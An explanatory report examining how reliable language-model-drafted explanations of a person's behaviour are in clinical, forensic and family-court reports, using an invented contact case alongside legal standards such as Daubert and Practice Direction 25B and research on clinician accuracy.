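# How reliable are language model explanations of a person's behaviour in clinical, forensic and child-protection reports?

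## What these reports explain, and how language models came to draft them

Psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers write reports about individual people that others use to make decisions. A clinic may use a report to choose a treatment, a court to decide whether a defendant was responsible for a crime, and a local authority to decide whether a child can safely live at home. Most of these reports include some explanation of why the person behaved as they did. In the last few years, some of these professionals have begun to draft parts of their reports with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

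The assessor is the professional who signs the report, and the person assessed is the one whose behaviour it explains. There are three main kinds of report, and an invented example of each shows what the assessor has to do.

A clinical assessment guides treatment. For example, when a woman is admitted to hospital after an overdose, a psychologist interviews her, reads her records and writes to her doctor. The letter usually centres on a case formulation, a structured set of hypotheses about what made her problems likely, what triggered them and what keeps them going. Her doctor can call the psychologist with questions, and if a hypothesis is wrong, this may well become clear in the next few sessions.

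A forensic report is written for a court. If a man has burned his neighbour's car, for example, the judge may need to know whether mental illness left the man unable to understand that this was wrong. This is a psycholegal question, meaning one about a person's mind or conduct that the court needs answered before it can apply the law. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) contrasts this work with writing an ordinary clinical note, which mainly records observations and treatment. A forensic psychiatrist has to interpret conflicting evidence, judge credibility, consider other explanations and then defend the reasoning against a lawyer who tries to discredit it.

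A child-protection assessment helps an authority or family court decide where a child should live and whom she should see. The social worker visits the home, talks to parents and teachers, and reads a file that may go back to the parents' own childhoods. If a father has missed many of the visits arranged with his daughter, for example, the court would like to know why.

All three kinds mix four sorts of statement:

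| | Description | Classification | Forecast | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | She took an overdose on Sunday and then rang her sister. | She has a depressive illness. | She may do it again within the year. | She did it because her partner had left. |
| Forensic | He bought petrol at nine and burned the car at eleven. | He has schizophrenia. | Without treatment he is likely to reoffend. | He did it because he believed the neighbour was spying on him from the car. |
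| Child protection | He missed several visits. | He has an avoidant attachment style. | He will go on missing visits. | He missed them because closeness frightens him. |

This report is about the last column, causal accounts, which state why a particular person did a particular thing. They are the hardest of the four to check. A reader can compare a description with the records, a classification with the published criteria, and a forecast with what later happens. Checking a causal account would require knowing what the woman would have done that Sunday if her partner had stayed, which nobody can observe.

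The columns can also overlap. An assessor may infer avoidant attachment partly from missed visits, then use it to explain those same visits. This looks like an explanation but only renames the behaviour.

### The contact case

The father in the third example is Mr K. **He is invented, and so is everything in his file.** A court has arranged for him to see his daughter at a contact centre, where staff supervise the visits. The file contains an attendance record on which he missed 7 of 12 visits. It also contains notes of neglect in his own childhood, a past episode of depression and one angry exchange with a social worker. An assessor gives the file to a language model and asks for a draft. In the draft, the cause of the missed visits is avoidant attachment rooted in childhood neglect. (Avoidant attachment is a habit of keeping emotional distance from the people one is close to. Attachment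 theory traces it to early care.)

The file holds two more facts, and they change the picture. The centre itself cancelled 2 of the 7 "missed" visits, so Mr K had 10 real chances to see his daughter and missed 5 of them. And he had worked a night shift before 5 of those 10 visits:

| | Missed | Attended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a night shift | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No night shift before | 1 | 4 | 5 |
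| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

He missed four of the five visits that followed a night shift and one of the other five. This doesn't prove that the shifts kept him away, because ten visits is a small number and a man who dreads a visit might volunteer for the shift before it. But an assessor who signs the draft unchanged gives the court a wrong count and only one explanation where the file supports at least two.

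### What a model does when someone asks it why

Software splits the language model's input, here the assessor's instructions and Mr K's file, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical function that uses those tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. A page of a report takes several hundred repetitions.

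The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then adjust these numbers further so that the model more often produces answers that people rate highly or that pass some test.

Suppose the assessor's notes mention childhood neglect, and the assessor types "Why did he miss contact?" Textbooks and case reports often link neglect in childhood to avoidant attachment, and avoidant attachment to parents who stay away, so a model will probably produce the same explanation. This is a guess about mechanism, because nobody can trace a given sentence back to its exact sources in the training text, but a model can easily produce a draft like Mr K's. According to Hudon, developers optimise these systems for plausible continuations of text, which does not ensure that the evidence supports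 each statement.

The answer may still be right, because plausible statements are often true. Current models also do much more than finish a sentence. They can read a file of several hundred pages, write out long intermediate reasoning, run code to count attendances, and compare explanations when the assessor asks. A good model may well notice the cancelled visits. But a model working from case notes has no access to Mr K. It can't watch him with his daughter, ring his employer, or ask him what happened on the mornings he didn't come. If a bus route closed in March and nobody wrote it down, the model's candidate explanations won't include the closure. An expert who works only from papers has the same limitation, but an assessor can normally make these enquiries.

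The model therefore produces a rationale, a plausible and well-worded reason for an act, but nobody has yet shown that the act occurred for that reason. If the assessor asks the model to justify the rationale, it will generate the justification in the same way.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

The software picks tokens with some randomness, so the same file and question can produce an explanation based on attachment in one run and on shift work in the next. Psychologists would call such a method unreliable. By reliability they mean how far different assessors, or repeated runs of a model, reach the same conclusion on the same case. Whether that conclusion is true is a separate matter, which they call validity and this report calls accuracy.

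Twenty runs on Mr K's file could all attribute his behaviour to avoidant attachment and all be wrong, so high agreement does not establish accuracy. Low agreement is more informative. If half the runs give attachment as the main cause and half give the shifts, and only one of these can be the main cause, then at least half the runs are wrong.

Lawyers use "reliable" differently from psychologists. In law, an opinion is reliable if it rests on sound methods, soundly applied, and so deserves weight. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court tied the reliability of scientific evidence to scientific validity, which is closer to what psychologists call accuracy than to what they call reliability. A software company can show that its tool gives the same output every time and truthfully tell a psychologist that it is reliable, but a judge who reads the same word in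 a report will take it to mean that the opinion is trustworthy.

### Where models enter the work

Language models first enter the process at the assessment meeting. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes "digital scribes" that record the meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. Dozens of English local authorities are piloting them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers about such tools across 17 authorities in England and Scotland. According to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*, the interviews suggested that the tools were spreading because of tight budgets, staff shortages and paperwork. An error at this stage can carry over into everything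 written afterwards. In Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* (2025), an experienced social worker gave the example of a tool that turned "the family is now a risk" into "the family is not a risk".

The next use is summarising the file and compiling chronologies from it. Hudon counts these tasks, along with indexing, among the better uses because a person can check the result against the documents and undo it. That safeguard works only if someone does check. In the contact case, a summary reading "missed 7 of 12 visits" would match the attendance record but still mislead the reader.

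An assessor can also ask a language model to write the formulation, the part of the report that explains the person's behaviour. Hudon finds too little evidence to support letting a model generate or materially shape psycholegal reasoning. One expert who answered the *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), run by Bond Solon, a British company that trains expert witnesses, used ChatGPT as a "debating board" for challenging opinions and never for content.

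Practice varies most in drafting. Among the same respondents, one built basic reports from transcripts and found that it saved little time. Another tried to turn a recorded consultation into a report and gave up. A third typed bullet points while talking to parents, had a model turn them into sentences, and did the analysis unaided. Others have gone further. In the Australian state of Victoria, the information commissioner investigated a child-protection worker's use of ChatGPT on a court report, and in Cornwall an independent social worker used Copilot in producing a parenting assessment for the family court, the journalist So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*. Sometimes the first draft comes from someone other than the assessor. One solicitor insisted on supplying an expert with a report that AI had already written. In a Bond Solon survey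 of 525 experts, 14% said they would accept such an instruction. The Law Society Gazette reported that a High Court judge, Mr Justice Waksman, called the solicitor's conduct "a gross breach of duty".

Experts in the Bond Solon survey mentioned using AI for grammar, concision and plainer language for the court, and one with dyslexia found that it helped in producing a more detailed report. Hudon cautions that even rewording, which seems the least risky use, can shift how much certainty, blame or danger a sentence conveys. For example, an editing tool asked to be concise may well change "shift work may have contributed" to "shift work contributed".

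### How many assessors use them

American psychologists' use of AI has grown quickly. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,742 psychologists in 2025. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*, 44% had never used AI tools at work, down from 71% a year earlier, while monthly use rose from 11% to 29%. Most of this use was for office work. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the association, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025) that psychologists used AI for emails, homework assignments, scribes and "maybe" some report writing. Particle.news' *Psychologists’ AI Use Jumps Even as Safety Concerns Rise* put use for diagnostic support at only 8%. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025), a survey of 528 psychologists, those who used AI to cut administrative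 work saved an average of 3.89 hours a week, which helps explain the growth. In the same survey, 13.3% of active users had entered patients' protected health information into the tools.

Psychiatrists have been slower to adopt AI. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), most respondents did not use AI in their practice, and the most common use was note-taking, at 26%.

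AI use was initially lower among expert witnesses. In Bond Solon's September 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% had used AI in that role, up from 9.31% the year before. Only 58 respondents were psychologists and 23 psychiatrists, and 73 worked in the family courts, so the figure mostly describes other experts, such as surgeons, nurses and engineers. *The admin behind the expertise*, a smaller survey of 184 experts in early 2026 by the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), a British membership body, found that most were open to tools that organise information but resistant to any that affect their judgement.

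Of the three professions, social workers use AI the most. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,179 US social workers between October 2025 and February 2026; 63.5% used AI in their current job, including 60.6% of those in child welfare and family services. About a third used it for correspondence and reporting, and 29.1% for clinical documentation. Few used it to assess a client's mental health (4.7%) or predict risk (4.2%). In Britain, Community Care's 2025 poll of 861 practitioners found that 30% used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% in September 2024. In Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, 24% of the 155 social workers who responded in spring 2025 had used generative AI without direction from their employer. By August 2025, more than half of England's local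 authorities were using language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025).

These are mostly surveys of people who chose to answer, and people with strong views about AI probably answered more often. The questions also differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable across professions. But where the same body asked twice, use had risen by at least two fifths in about a year, so the 2025 figures are likely too low for the end of 2026.

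The numbers are much weaker for causal accounts in particular, because the categories are ones such as "correspondence", "clinical documentation" and "note-taking", and a sentence explaining why Mr K missed his visits could belong to any of them. A social worker who asked for a tidy write-up of the file and also got an explanation could honestly tick "documentation".

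## What a report must show before its explanation counts as evidence

Family courts in England and Wales ask experts for causal accounts directly. The model questions for experts in children's cases, printed in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction Amendments* (2012), include one about the "likely explanation" for a child's difficulties. An assessor in the contact case could easily receive the same question about Mr K. The rules on how to answer it are older than language models and bind the person who signs the report, whoever or whatever drafted it. (Courts have since added some rules about AI itself.)

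### Daubert and Rule 702 in the United States

*Daubert*, the 1993 decision that tied legal reliability to scientific validity, was itself about a cause. Two families sued a drug company, alleging that its anti-nausea medicine had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method before the jury hears the result, and suggested five things to look at:

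- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so
- whether the work has gone through peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- whether any standards control how people apply the method
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The Court meant these as a flexible guide. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience rather than science, as clinicians do in much of their work.

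In *Daubert* the Court also warned against using good science for the wrong purpose. Knowing that the moon was full can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but without a proven link it can't help them decide whether a man was likelier to behave irrationally that night. Similarly, researchers have shown that trained raters can score the same attachment interview alike, but this doesn't establish that the score explains why a father stayed away from a contact centre on a particular Saturday. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when only the expert's word connects the data to the conclusion.

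Under the current Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the party offering an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. Before December 2023, the last condition was that the expert "has reliably applied" them. Under the new wording, the judge must look at the opinion itself, and so at whether the expert has concluded more than the method can support.

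Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that the change took six years of committee work. According to the committee's notes, quoted by DLA Piper (2023), many judges had wrongly been leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough facts and had applied the method properly. The amendment confirms that the judge decides these questions first and that the party offering the evidence bears the burden, as JD Supra explains. Capra also recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic science for the President's science advisers, asked the committee for standards that would keep forensic testimony valid and not overstated. The committee's 2023 note advises forensic experts against claiming certainty when their method is subjective, and encourages judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

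Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts, while state courts hear most American custody, child-protection and criminal cases. Most states use a standard close to *Daubert*, but courts in New York and Illinois, for example, still ask mainly whether the field generally accepts the method.

### Practice Direction 25B in England and Wales

English judges are less inclined to exclude an expert. In *H (Children)* (2026), McFarlane, Lewison and Jackson repeated the Court of Appeal's view that judges should regulate expert evidence mainly by hearing it and then deciding how much weight to give it. In children's cases the control comes earlier, because nobody may instruct an expert without the court's permission, which the court should give only when the evidence is necessary. The judge may then disagree with the expert but must give reasons, according to The Transparency Project's *The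 Use of Experts in Family Court Cases Involving Children*.

Practice Direction 25B, which supplements the Family Procedure Rules, sets out what an expert's report must contain. The expert owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to whoever is paying. The expert must identify the facts and research behind each opinion and separate factual assumptions from the deductions drawn from them. The expert must also describe the "process of differential diagnosis", meaning how they chose between possible explanations, and point out anything in the case that is contradictory or doesn't fit. They must state whether each proposition is a hypothesis or an opinion that rests on tested and peer-reviewed technique. If an opinion is provisional, they must explain why and what further information would settle it.

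Where experts could reasonably differ, the report must summarise the range of opinion and identify any "unknown cause", for example where there is too little information to establish one. So an expert asked why someone did something may answer that nobody can tell. An assessor working from a model's draft may need to add this answer, since Hudon warns that AI outputs often understate uncertainty unless the user's procedure forces them to state it explicitly. The practice direction also recommends a balance sheet of the factors for and against an opinion.

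The expert then signs a statement of truth, confirming which facts are within their own knowledge and that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions". Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 25 Experts and Assessors*, the parties may send written questions to clarify the report, and the answers become part of it. These requirements date from January 2013. In 2025 the Family Procedure Rule Committee consulted on the draft amendments in its *Unregulated Experts FPRC Update*, which added conditions about the expert's regulated status but did not change the duties about reasoning.

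### Re Y: an explanation that came before the facts

*Re Y (Experts and Alienating Behaviour)* (2026) shows what can happen when a court accepts a causal account too early. In 2019 a family court was hearing a case about two children, aged 12 and 9, whose parents each accused the other of serious abuse. The court had scheduled a hearing to find out what had happened, but the judge heard a psychologist first. She had concluded from attachment-based interviews that the mother was projecting anger from her own childhood onto the father and had turned the children against him. When the judge asked, she said she would not change her recommendations if he found the alleged physical abuse proved. He heard no other witness, accepted her analysis and later moved the children to their father. They had no contact with their mother until 2025.

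Sir Andrew McFarlane, President of the Family Division, set the findings aside in January 2026. The psychologist was neither registered with the statutory regulator nor chartered by the British Psychological Society, but McFarlane considered the central error to be a reversal of roles. Under a long-established principle, judges decide the facts and experts advise on the basis of those facts.

McFarlane described an order of reasoning for future cases, based on guidance from the Family Justice Council, an advisory body. Suppose a child refuses to see her father and he blames her mother. The court first considers whether his own conduct explains the refusal, and whether the child feels closer to her mother, as children often do. It asks whether the mother did something that led to the refusal only after ruling out both explanations. Courts shouldn't appoint an expert in such a case until the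 facts are clear. This procedure was written for a child's refusal, but the same reasoning applies to Mr K's absences. The judge or assessor should find out what happened before explaining it, and should consider ordinary explanations before psychological ones.

McFarlane also drew on two judgments by Mrs Justice Judd about the same psychologist's work. In *P v M* (2023) she gave the analysis no weight because it relied narrowly on the psychologist's own reading of attachment interviews rather than on the evidence as a whole. In *O v C* (2025) she pointed out that an assessment of a mother's attachment is not a finding about how the mother behaved. The model's draft about Mr K has the same weakness and less evidence to support it, because nobody has interviewed him about attachment.

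*Re Y* also firmly advises that courts should not permit the instruction of a psychologist who is neither registered nor chartered unless there are clear reasons. Since 20 July 2026, the rules have required a regulated expert in most children's cases, with exceptions described in the Expert Witness Institute's *Restrictions on unregulated experts in family law children proceedings*. The Transparency Project's *The end of unregulated expert witnesses in family courts* (2026) cautions that registration is a minimum and doesn't guarantee a good assessment.

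### The professions' own guidelines

Professional bodies ask for much the same things. The American Psychological Association's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology* (2013) encourage practitioners to look for information that would distinguish between plausible rival hypotheses, to keep observations, inferences and conclusions separate, and to disclose the sources of their opinions. Practitioners who have not examined the person should make clear how this limits their conclusions. The guidelines are aspirational, so departing from them is not automatically misconduct.

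Hudon summarises two sets of guidance for psychiatrists. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law asks members to be honest, strive for objectivity, use all the available data and distinguish verified from unverified information. The Canadian Academy of Psychiatry and the Law requires the report to document omissions, disclose limitations and explicitly link the data to the final opinion.

### Standards of proof

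Family courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers usually call the preponderance of the evidence. The party who asserts a fact must show that it is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

An explanation can be the most likely one and still not meet the civil standard of proof. Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about Mr K and thinks there is a 40% chance that avoidant attachment was the main reason for his absences, a 35% chance that it was the night shifts and a 25% chance that it was something else. Attachment is the most likely explanation, but there is a 60% chance that it is wrong, so it has not been proved. An assessor, or a model asked for "the cause", can easily present the most likely explanation as if it were proved.

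A court does not have to accept the best explanation it is offered. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), a ship had sunk in calm water, and its owners blamed a collision with a submarine that nobody had seen. The trial judge thought this extremely improbable but accepted it because he had ruled out the insurers' alternative. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed because he could have held that the owners had not proved their case.

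Once a judge finds a fact proved, the law treats it as certain. Lord Hoffmann explained in *Re B* (2008) that the law uses only two values here, 0 and 1. Later professionals therefore build on a causal account as fact even if the judge thought it only 55% likely. In *Re Y*, the family court refused in early 2020 to revisit the findings based on the psychologist's analysis, and refused again after the mother applied in 2021.

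In a criminal case, the proof an explanation needs depends on who must prove it and in which court. In the case of the man who burned his neighbour's car, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he started the fire and had the state of mind the offence requires, but it doesn't normally have to prove his motive. If he pleads insanity in England, he must prove it on the balance of probabilities. An American federal court would require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard, so the same statement about his delusion could be enough in England but not in the federal court.

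The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 governs only whether the judge lets the expert testify. An opinion that meets it may still not persuade anyone.

### Why a clinic can work with less

A psychologist treating Mr K could reasonably start from the attachment hypothesis with little evidence. She might discuss with him what he feels on the morning of a visit and see whether that helps. If he moved to day shifts and attended the next six visits without a change in how he felt about closeness, she would probably drop the idea, and they would have lost a few sessions. Treatment is an imperfect test, since people improve for many reasons and therapists can miss signs that they are wrong. But the psychologist keeps seeing the patient, so she has repeated chances to notice a mistake.

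A court order can remove those chances. In 2020 the judge in *Re Y* barred contact until the mother had completed the therapy the psychologist recommended. Taking part would have meant accepting the analysis, which she disputed, so she refused and the separation continued. Without contact, nobody could see how she and the children would have got on.

Working hypotheses can also be reused outside the setting they were written for. A therapist's letter may mention "probable avoidant attachment" as something to explore, and years later the letter may end up in a court bundle. An assessor who copies the phrase into a report, or accepts a model's summary that drops the word "probable", gives it more weight than the therapist intended.

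### The six requirements

None of these texts contains a list of six requirements, but between them they support the following:

| A causal account needs | Main support |
|---|---|
| Facts traceable to a source | Practice Direction 25B (facts and material relied on); Rule 702 (sufficient facts or data); the American academy (verified and unverified information) |
| Facts kept apart from inference | Practice Direction 25B (assumptions and deductions); *Re Y*; the American Psychological Association |
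| A method with a known error rate | *Daubert*; the 2023 note to Rule 702; in part, Practice Direction 25B (hypothesis or tested technique) |
| Rival explanations weighed | Practice Direction 25B (differential diagnosis, balance sheet); *Re Y*; the American Psychological Association |
| Reasoning the assessor can reproduce under questioning | Part 25 (written questions); the statement of truth; the Canadian academy (link from data to opinion) |
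| Limits and confidence stated | Practice Direction 25B (provisional opinions, unknown cause); the Canadian academy; the 2023 note to Rule 702 |

The support for these requirements is uneven. No text makes a known error rate compulsory, and for most causal accounts nobody has measured one. An assessor without a measured rate can still comply with Practice Direction 25B by labelling the account a hypothesis. The requirement about questioning is partly an inference from the procedure, though a recent case lends it some support. In *M v F* (2026) a father challenged a report by Cafcass, the body that advises English family courts on children's welfare, because the officer who wrote it had used an unpublished assessment tool. According to Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F [2026] EWFC 187 (B)* (2026), the judge questioned the fairness of relying on tools that the parties and the court cannot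 scrutinise, but still found the officer's recommendations sound.

Now take the sentence "Mr K misses visits because of avoidant attachment".

1. **Source.** It cites none. The attendance record behind it includes two visits that the centre cancelled, so the traceable fact is that he missed 5 of 10.
2. **Fact and inference.** The sentence runs three kinds of statement together. The absences are a matter of record, "avoidant attachment" is a classification that nobody has assessed, and "because" is an inference.
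3. **Method.** There is no known error rate for inferring a father's attachment style from case notes, or for getting from that style to the reason for a missed visit.
4. **Rivals.** The night shifts are missing, as are his past depression and his row with the social worker.
5. **Questioning.** A barrister might ask why a man who avoids closeness came to four of the five visits that didn't follow a night shift. An assessor who took the sentence from a model's draft may have no answer.
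6. **Limits.** The reader can't tell that nobody asked Mr K for his reasons, or that the whole pattern rests on ten visits.

The sentence fails all six, although it could still be true. The assessor could present it as one hypothesis, with the shifts as another, and name what would help to decide between them, such as an interview with Mr K and his work rota.

### Courts often admit weak evidence anyway

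There is good evidence that few courts work as these rules describe. Neal, Slobogin, Saks and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, reviewed 364 assessment tools that psychologists reported using in legal cases. Researchers had tested about 90% of the tools in some way, but Neal and colleagues found clear evidence of general acceptance in the profession for only about two thirds, and only about 40% had mostly favourable reviews in the standard reference works. General acceptance was only weakly related to quality, which is a problem for courts that rely on it.

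Neal and colleagues also found that lawyers challenged the assessment evidence in 5.1% of the cases they sampled. A little more than half of those challenges concerned validity. About a third of all challenges succeeded, or fewer than 2 in every 100 cases. There were almost no challenges to the most scientifically suspect tools, so the low rate of objections is not reassuring.

These figures are about tests and similar instruments. An assessor can write a causal account without using any, so the study doesn't measure how often courts accept weak accounts. Courts are unlikely to screen these accounts better than they screen tests, because a lawyer can look up a test's published reviews but has no similar source for a paragraph of interpretation.

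England doesn't seem very different. Expert evidence is supposed to be necessary, but McFarlane, the President of the Family Division, reported in guidance (2021) that courts "almost invariably" grant applications to instruct an expert. In *Re Y*, the mother's barrister argued in 2019 that the judge should establish the facts before hearing the expert. The argument failed, although McFarlane later called it entirely correct. The judge relied partly on the lack of any successful challenge to the psychologist's method. He was also reassured that Cafcass officers and the local authority agreed with her, although the children's guardian and the local authority had reported after the psychologist and may have been influenced by her.

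So the objection is largely right about what courts admit. A judge's acceptance of a similar report last year is therefore poor evidence that its reasoning was sound, and an assessor can't count on the other side to catch a mistake. The rules do give people grounds to challenge an explanation later. The mother in *Re Y* eventually did so, but by then her daughter was an adult and her son was 15.

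## How accurate human experts are at the same work

An assessor could have written, without a language model, that Mr K stays away because of avoidant attachment. The psychologist in *Re Y* drew the same kind of conclusion from her own interviews. Whether a model's draft is good enough therefore depends partly on how good the human version would have been. Psychologists have measured their own accuracy since the 1950s, but mostly on questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a prisoner reoffended.

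### Experts against statistical rules

To help a parole board judge which prisoners will reoffend, a psychologist can read each prisoner's file, perhaps interview him, and form an impression. Alternatively, a clerk can take a few facts from the file, such as the prisoner's age and number of convictions, multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. Statisticians choose the weights by studying earlier prisoners whose later records are known. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), call these the clinical and the mechanical method. The two methods may use the same facts and differ only in how they combine them.

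In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate or better. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 studies covering a wide range of predictions, and mechanical methods, such as statistical formulas, still almost always did as well as clinicians or better.

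Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis of those studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly tied. Clinicians did relatively worse when their information included a clinical interview, which is a concern for professions that rely on interviews.

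Some of these studies came from medicine, education and other fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, statistical formulas were again somewhat more accurate than clinicians. In the most rigorous group of studies, the gain was 13%. The size of the gain varied with the type of prediction, the setting and how much information the clinicians and the formulas had.

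### Experience and confidence

A lawyer who wants a better opinion will usually look for a more senior expert. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in a companion analysis from the same project, pooled 75 studies in which researchers had compared the accuracy of 4,607 clinicians with their training or clinical experience. More experienced clinicians were reliably more accurate, but only slightly. The effect size, d, was 0.12. (This is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the spread within the groups. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small.)

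Spengler and colleagues describe this as a gain of almost 13% in accuracy, but that is a relative figure, and the absolute gain is smaller. If clinicians as a whole get half of their judgements right, a d of 0.12 means that the more experienced ones get about 53 in 100 right and the less experienced about 47, and 53 is nearly 13% more than 47. The 13% gain for statistical rules is probably also relative, in which case the rule gets about six more cases right in every hundred.

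A later analysis, *Experience in Clinical Judgment*, covered another 6,685 clinicians in studies from 1997 to 2010 and found nearly the same effect, a d of 0.16. Experience probably helps so little partly because clinicians seldom find out whether they were right. People who write court reports must find out even less often, because they rarely see the family again after the case ends.

Extra information about a case can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a real man in four instalments. The first contained a few basic facts, and the others covered his childhood, his student years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's typical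 behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% correct on average.

| After instalment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |

By the end of Oskamp's study, the judges thought they were right about half the time, but they were right a little more than a quarter of the time. The psychologists did no better than the students. Of the studies in this section, this one is the most similar to an assessor's work on Mr K's file, because the judges had to understand one man from his history.

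Oskamp's study was small and concerned a single man, and later research gives a slightly better picture of clinicians. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, which they note is better than researchers had assumed. It is still weak, because a correlation of that size means confidence accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, as Oskamp's judges did, so his design may exaggerate the problem for an expert who gives one opinion. But in a contested case the papers often arrive in stages, and the assessor may have formed a view long before the last bundle.

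Confidence is also a poor guide to whether someone is pretending. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* (Scarpazza, Miolla and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which experienced psychiatrists interviewed depressed patients and actors pretending to be depressed. The psychiatrists could barely tell them apart, yet they rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 10 for the patients and 7.1 for the actors.

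### How often forensic experts agree

In forensic work, researchers have mainly measured how well experts agree, because that takes only two experts and one case, whereas measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Most of the studies concern whether defendants in American criminal courts are competent, meaning fit to stand trial now, or whether they were sane at the time of the offence.

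Guarnera and Murrie pooled studies of real evaluations in *Field Reliability of Competency and Sanity Opinions* (2017). Pairs of evaluators agreed in anything from 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the study. But two people who both say "sane" most of the time will often agree by luck, so researchers usually report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

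A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The pooled kappas were 0.49 for competency and 0.41 for sanity, with a margin of error for sanity of 0.29 to 0.53.

As an invented example of a kappa of 0.41, suppose two evaluators each find 20% of defendants insane. They would agree 68% of the time by chance alone, compared with 81% at this kappa. Most of that agreement is about defendants both consider sane. When one evaluator finds a defendant insane, the other agrees only about 53% of the time.

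Some disagreement comes from lawyers choosing experts who will help their side, but experts also disagree when neither side hires them. Hawaii's courts send defendants to three independent evaluators, whom the state certifies through forensic training, according to The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013). *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that all three evaluators agreed about criminal responsibility in 23 of 50 cases in one Hawaiian sample, and that another analysis found an average kappa of 0.39 between pairs. Evaluators can also disagree about diagnosis. Palo Alto University summarises a study in which independent evaluators agreed completely on a defendant's diagnoses in under 20% of cases.

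Sanity opinions include a judgement about what caused the behaviour. According to Scarpazza and colleagues, the expert must decide whether the defendant has a mental disorder, whether it affected his ability to understand or to choose, and whether it caused the crime. If the man who burned his neighbour's car had stolen a jacket from a shop instead, a delusion about the neighbour would probably not explain the theft. Scarpazza and colleagues call the judgement about cause arbitrary when experts don't follow accepted guidelines, and think it may add to the disagreement between experts. They argue for using brain scans and laboratory tests alongside interviews, so they have some reason to stress the weaknesses of interviews. The kappa of 0.41 measures agreement on the whole opinion, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement is about cause.

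*Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence* is a rare study that comes closer to testing how well experts explain why a person acted. It compared an expert witness's ratings of what 55 patients had been thinking when they committed a violent act, such as whether a patient believed someone had treated him unfairly, with ratings by the treating clinician and an independent research clinician. Agreement was moderate to good. Agreement about the patients' symptoms at the time was more variable, and was poor for several kinds of hallucination. So experts can sometimes agree about a person's state of mind during an act, but they could still all be wrong, particularly if they heard the same story from the patient.

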